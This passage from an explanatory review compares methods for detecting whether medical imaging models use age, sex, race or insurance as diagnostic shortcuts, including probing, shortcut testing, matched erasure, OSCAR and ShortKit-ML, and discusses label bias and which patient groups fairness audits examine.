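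Glocker and colleagues compare probing to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. Probing should flag every model that uses the attribute, along with an unknown number that do not. Among Brown and colleagues' networks that encoded age about equally well, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age in those trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on skewed data.

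The claim of perfect sensitivity also needs qualifying because a simple probe can miss information that a more complex model could use. Sharma removed age from a retinal network's features until a simple probe could do no better than guess. A small neural network could still identify patients aged 60 or over with an AUC of 0.72, the same as before the removal. A simple probe that finds nothing is therefore reassuring only if the model's final layer is equally simple.

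### Shortcut testing: varying how much a model encodes

If a network uses age as a shortcut, making it encode more age should make it less fair. Brown and colleagues' shortcut testing puts this to the test directly. For pleural effusion, they worked through five steps with a public collection of chest X-rays:

1. They gave each network two final layers that shared the same features. One detected pleural effusion and the other estimated age.
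2. They varied the influence of the age layer during training. Positive settings made the features hold more information about age, and negative settings removed it. With 25 settings and five random starts for each, they trained 125 networks.
3. They froze each network and trained a probe to estimate age. The probe's average error, in years, measured encoding.
4. They measured how quickly the true-positive and false-positive rates changed with age.
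5. They calculated the rank correlation between encoding and unfairness, leaving out networks with an AUC below 0.8.

In the third step, the error in estimating age has natural limits. A network trained only to estimate age was wrong by 6.4 years on average, and guessing the average age for everyone was wrong by 13.6 years. The correlation is unreliable unless the settings cover most of the range between these two errors.

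For the fourth step, the researchers fitted one curve for the true-positive rate and one for the false-positive rate, with slopes *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub>. Their measure of unfairness is the average steepness:

*s* = (|*b*<sub>1</sub>| + |*b*<sub>2</sub>|) / 2

Performance changes by a factor of about e<sup>*s*Δ*a*</sup> over an age difference of Δ*a* years, so *s* = 0.02 means a change of about 22% per decade.

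They repeated the experiment after dropping some patients from the data to strengthen or remove the link between age and effusion. The probe's error is larger when a network encodes less information about age, so a negative correlation indicates a shortcut.

| Data | Average age difference, ill minus healthy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 |
| Skewed | 11.2 years | −0.668 |
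| Balanced | Close to zero | 0.116, not significant |

The results followed the expected order, which is good evidence that the method works. Networks trained on the skewed data had a slightly higher average AUC than those trained on the original data (0.901 against 0.882), because age had become more informative. A developer who looked only at AUC would therefore have preferred the least fair networks. Balancing the data made the networks fairer without reducing the AUC.

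The researchers then tested race in networks that detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on X-rays from Stanford. The correlation was 0.469. It is positive because they measured encoding by the probe's AUC, which rises as a network encodes more information about race. Some of the networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so the shortcut had no benefit that justified keeping it.

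This result seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that removing race hardly affected diagnoses. But they trained only the final layer and looked for changes in AUC, while Brown and colleagues trained whole networks and compared error rates at a threshold. A gap in missed disease may not show up in AUC, as the results for pleural effusion in Black patients showed.

The acne model's unfairness had another cause. It encoded age strongly and was much less likely to recognise acne in older patients, with a difference in performance of up to 53% per decade. Yet changing how much age it encoded did not consistently change its fairness (correlation −0.177, not significant). Acne may look different in older people, the training set may contain too few of them, or their labels may be worse, and removing age information from the model would probably fix none of these.

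The evidence against an age shortcut for acne is weaker than it sounds. The correlation is not much weaker than the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut for effusion, and it would have been statistically significant if the researchers had found it in twice as many networks. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the method detects shortcuts but does not measure their size.

Shortcut testing also requires the training data, a record of the attribute for every patient, and enough computing power to train all the networks. A developer can meet these conditions, but a hospital that buys a finished model usually can't. The method isn't specific to age or race, so a developer whose records include insurance type could test that too.

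### Matched erasure: removing age and sex from the features

A model may lose accuracy when researchers erase an attribute from its features, as Kim and colleagues did. The model may have used the attribute as a shortcut, or the attribute and the disease may overlap, as when a disease changes the image in the same way ageing does. Sharma's matched erasure test is meant to distinguish these two explanations.

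A network turns each image into a list of numbers, *x*. The test finds the direction in which these numbers differ between older and younger patients, and does the same for the two sexes:

*d*<sub>age</sub> = mean(*x* | age ≥ 60) − mean(*x* | age < 60)

*d*<sub>sex</sub> = mean(*x* | one sex) − mean(*x* | the other sex)

After adjusting these directions to be at right angles and of length one, Sharma puts them in the rows of a matrix *D* and subtracts the part of *x* that lies along them:

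*x̃* = *x* − *D*<sup>T</sup>*Dx*

Sharma then retrains a simple disease classifier on the new features. The cost of erasure is the change in AUC, which is negative if removing age and sex does harm:

Δ = AUC(*x̃*) − AUC(*x*)

Next, Sharma pairs each ill patient with a healthy one of the same sex and within two years of age, then repeats the procedure on the pairs. Any loss in performance that remains should come from an overlap rather than a shortcut.

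Removing any two directions can cost a little accuracy. To allow for this, Sharma reassigns the ages and sexes at random among the matched patients, removes the resulting directions, and averages the cost over 20 such shuffles. The excess cost is

*E* = Δ<sub>matched</sub> − average Δ<sub>shuffled</sub>

For example, if removing the real directions changes the AUC by −0.012 and removing the shuffled ones changes it by −0.010, the excess is −0.002. The final result is the average excess over 20 random pairings.

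For glaucoma, Sharma tested three networks on PAPILA, the image set with younger healthy subjects. RETFound and Dual-IFM had been trained on retinal images, while DINOv2 had been trained on everyday photographs.

| Network | Change in AUC, all patients | Average excess after matching on age |
|---|---|---|
| RETFound | −0.057 | +0.017 |
| DINOv2 | −0.090 | +0.003 |
| Dual-IFM | −0.032 | +0.010 |

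The loss of accuracy disappeared in all three networks, as expected if they had used age as a shortcut. They had also learned something about glaucoma itself, since they distinguished the matched ill and healthy eyes with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.80. DINOv2 encoded only about half as much information about age as RETFound but lost more accuracy without it, which is another reason not to assume that a network uses the information it encodes.

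PAPILA had only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex as well. In the larger ODIR-5K collection, matching on age alone left RETFound with an excess of −0.008, with the same sign in 19 of the 20 pairings, which looked like an overlap between glaucoma and ageing. After Sharma matched on sex too, the excess was −0.0003. Networks that detected enlarged hearts on chest X-rays showed the same pattern. Anyone using the test therefore needs to match on every attribute they remove.

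### Checking the test with planted answers

Sharma also ran the test on data altered to have a known answer. The first check used younger healthy subjects, which widened the age difference between ill and healthy patients from 5.3 to 9.3 years. RETFound's ordinary drop in performance after erasure nearly doubled, from −0.030 to −0.058, but the excess drop after age matching hardly changed (−0.006 and −0.005). The matching had removed the added shortcut, as intended.

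The second check used invented diagnoses that depended partly on true age, so any age effect was a shortcut. The test gave the right answer in all six trials with RETFound, but wrongly reported an overlap in three of six with DINOv2. These false results were as large as 0.005, so Sharma does not interpret any excess below that.

In the third check, Sharma planted an overlap by shifting the features of ill patients in the direction of ageing.

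| Features | Size of the shift, in standard deviations | Change in AUC, all patients | Average excess after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal (RETFound) | 0 | −0.022 | +0.001 |
| Retinal (RETFound) | 0.25 | −0.081 | −0.004 |
| Retinal (RETFound) | 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.007 |
| Chest X-ray (DINOv2) | 0 | −0.023 | 0.000 |
| Chest X-ray (DINOv2) | 0.25 | −0.048 | −0.010 |
| Chest X-ray (DINOv2) | 0.5 | −0.075 | −0.024 |

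The excess grew with the overlap but stayed very small on retinal images, because the classifier could use other features to rebuild most of what Sharma had removed. The smaller planted overlap nearly quadrupled the ordinary performance loss, yet the excess stayed below the 0.005 limit. In another version, where the invented diagnosis depended on the network's estimate of the eye's age, the test detected no overlap.

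Sharma concludes that a shortcut best explains every drop in performance in the study. This seems well supported for enlarged hearts, since the test detected even the smaller overlap in chest X-rays. For glaucoma, the results show that much of the benefit from age came from the mix of patients, but they don't rule out a moderate overlap with ageing.

The study covers age and sex, not race or insurance, and neither retinal dataset records ethnicity. Researchers could match patients by race or insurance in the same way, but the effects might be too small to interpret. Removing race lowered the performance of Kim and colleagues' networks by only 0.0015 on average, well under Sharma's limit. Matching on insurance would also remove real differences in risk, as matching on age does.

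### Comparing the regions that networks rely on

An attribution map marks the parts of an image that contributed most to a network's prediction. Looking at these maps can expose a visible shortcut, such as a metal marker on an X-ray, but not an invisible one. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) compare the maps statistically instead. Their method, OSCAR, builds on the ranking of brain regions that some of them had used for Alzheimer's disease.

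OSCAR needs three networks: the one being tested, one trained for the same diagnosis on balanced data, and one trained to recognise the sensitive attribute. It divides every image into regions, ranks the regions by importance to each network, and takes each region's median rank across all the images. It then calculates the partial correlation between the tested network's ranking and the attribute network's, controlling for the balanced network's ranking. A high partial correlation suggests that the tested network relies more than the diagnosis requires on regions that reveal the attribute.

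The researchers tried this on 10,000 Stanford X-rays, chosen so that almost all the patients with pleural effusion were women and almost all those without it were men, with only 50 exceptions. The partial correlation was about 0.9 for one type of network and 0.8 for another, and it fell towards zero as they added more exceptions. A probe would have been little help here because it recovered sex from the first type of network about equally well after skewed training (AUC 0.92) and balanced training (AUC 0.91).

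Achara and colleagues also report that removing the direction for sex from the skewed networks' features did not affect how well the networks classified images. Yet these networks did much worse than balanced ones on patients who did not fit the pattern. An erasure test that finds no loss of performance is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores an attribute, which is a reason for caution about Kim and colleagues' result for race.

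OSCAR also has limitations. Two networks can rely on the same region for different reasons; the heart's outline, for example, might help to identify both a patient's sex and heart disease. The method also requires images that line up with one another and maps that reflect what the network uses. The medical experiments covered only sex, with far more skew than a real hospital would have.

Knowing which regions were suspicious did little to help correct the X-ray networks. Reducing the weight of those regions raised accuracy in the group with the worst results from 26% to 30% in one network but lowered it from 35% to 33% in the other.

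### Combining many tests in ShortKit-ML

Since every test has weaknesses, one option is to run several and count how many detect a problem. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents free software for this, with more than 20 detection methods. The paper evaluates 13 methods that need only a model's features, the labels and the patients' attributes.

Three of the 13 methods flagged a shortcut every time on artificial data that contained none. The researchers could run 12 of the methods on artificial data, and requiring at least seven of them to agree eliminated these false alarms. But this rule would have missed a weak shortcut that only five methods flagged.

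The researchers recommend ignoring the three unreliable methods, which leaves ten for the chest X-rays. Three or four of these detected race in the Stanford data, and two did in the Boston data. The true support may be even weaker, because one of the ten, based on frequency patterns, was among the methods that most often gave a positive result on the X-rays. It always gave false positives on artificial data with 512 features per image, and some of the X-ray networks produce even more features (768).

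The simple probes in the toolkit detected sex but missed race. Cajas and colleagues suggest that networks encode race in a more complex form. Kim and colleagues' results make this doubtful, because their simple probes recovered race from X-rays taken at the same Boston hospital with an average AUC of 0.83. Kim and colleagues used about 182,000 images of Black and White patients, whereas Cajas and colleagues had about 1,500 images from that hospital and put all non-White patients in one group, which could easily hide a signal.

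Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence if they all measure the same thing. Most of these methods look for information about the attribute in the model's features, and finding it is evidence that the model encodes the attribute. Cajas and colleagues say that a detection does not show that the model relies on the attribute or harms anyone.

### Tests that need only the scores

A hospital that buys a model may see only its scores, and Sharma proposes two statistics for this situation. The first is the rank correlation between score and age among patients without the disease. The second is the AUC for all patients minus the AUC for matched patients, which shows how much of the model's apparent accuracy depends on age differences.

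The first statistic was 0.26 to 0.30 on PAPILA, where age and glaucoma are closely linked, and 0.07 to 0.11 on ODIR-5K. An eye specialist also compared the ten healthy PAPILA eyes that scored highest for glaucoma with the ten that scored lowest. The high-scoring eyes came from people who were 15 years older on average, but the two groups had similar optic discs.

These statistics can reveal a change that doesn't show up in overall accuracy. When Sharma fine-tuned part of RETFound on PAPILA, the network became more dependent on age without becoming more accurate. Its AUC stayed at about 0.83, but the correlation between score and age in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50, and the drop in AUC from matching grew from 0.04 to about 0.10.

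Sharma argues that a real link between age and disease can't explain a correlation between scores and age among healthy patients. This seems too strong. Suppose glaucoma affects 2% of people at 50 and 6% at 75. A model that uses this fact correctly will give higher scores to 75-year-olds, including the healthy ones, because the diagnosis isn't one of its inputs. The correlation shows that scores depend on age, but there can be a good reason for that. The correlation is more useful for comparing two versions of a model than for judging one.

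### When the recorded diagnosis is wrong

These tests rely on the recorded label being correct, which is a particular problem for insurance and neighbourhood. In the earlier example with polluted air, more publicly insured people were ill, but doctors had diagnosed the same number of people in each group.

A model trained on those diagnoses would pass every test that relies on them. Insurance alone would predict the label no better than guessing, and its utility in G-AUDIT would be zero. Removing insurance from the model's features would not lower its measured performance. Shortcut testing would find equal error rates, because it would count the undiagnosed patients as healthy. The model's scores for people recorded as healthy would be the same in both groups.

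If one insurance group had more diagnoses, several of the tests would flag insurance status, but they could not show whether that group was sicker or just better diagnosed.

Detecting label bias requires an independent measure of health, such as the blood tests in UK Biobank or the laboratory results in the care-management audit. Counterfactual vignettes don't require a label, but they can show only that a model uses an attribute, not whether it should use it.

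### Which groups do audits compare?

Most of these tests can find a shortcut only if someone has recorded the attribute involved and decided to check it. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI from 2020 to 2024. In 90% of them, researchers compared demographic groups, most often by sex (67%) or by race and ethnicity (64%). Only 14 studies (19%) used any socioeconomic factor. Six used insurance, five income and five education.

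The 19% may be an overestimate, because the category also includes smoking and self-reported health. The review's list of attributes does not include neighbourhood deprivation. On the other hand, Mahamadou and colleagues searched only one database for articles containing the phrase "bias mitigation", so they could have missed audits that measured a gap without trying to fix it.

Interviews with patients, clinicians and developers about three AI tools at Stanford's health system identified 11 groups at risk of unfair treatment, most of them defined by social circumstances or illness. Asking the people who will use a tool, or be subject to it, may therefore be a practical way to decide which attributes to test.

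The table lists what each test requires. Three of the tests come from earlier sections: changing details in a vignette, testing at another hospital, and comparing scores with an independent measure of health.

| Test | Access needed | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the label from attributes alone | Labels and patient attributes | The data offer a possible shortcut |
| G-AUDIT | Training data and attributes | An attribute predicts the label and a model could detect it |
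| Probing | The model's features and attributes | The model encodes the attribute |
| Shortcut testing | Training data, attributes and the means to train many models | Unfairness rises or falls with encoding |
| Matched erasure | Features, labels and attributes | The benefit from an attribute disappears among matched patients |
| OSCAR | Images, attributes, the model and two comparison models | The model relies on regions that reveal the attribute |
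| ShortKit-ML | Features, labels and attributes | Several methods agree, mostly about encoding |
| Score-only statistics | Scores, labels and attributes | Scores depend on the attribute |
| Counterfactual vignettes | The ability to question the model | Changing a stated detail changes the answer |
| Testing at another hospital | The model and labelled data from that hospital | Accuracy and subgroup gaps do or do not carry over |
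| Independent measure of health | Scores, attributes and test results that don't depend on diagnosis | Patients with the same score are sicker in one group |
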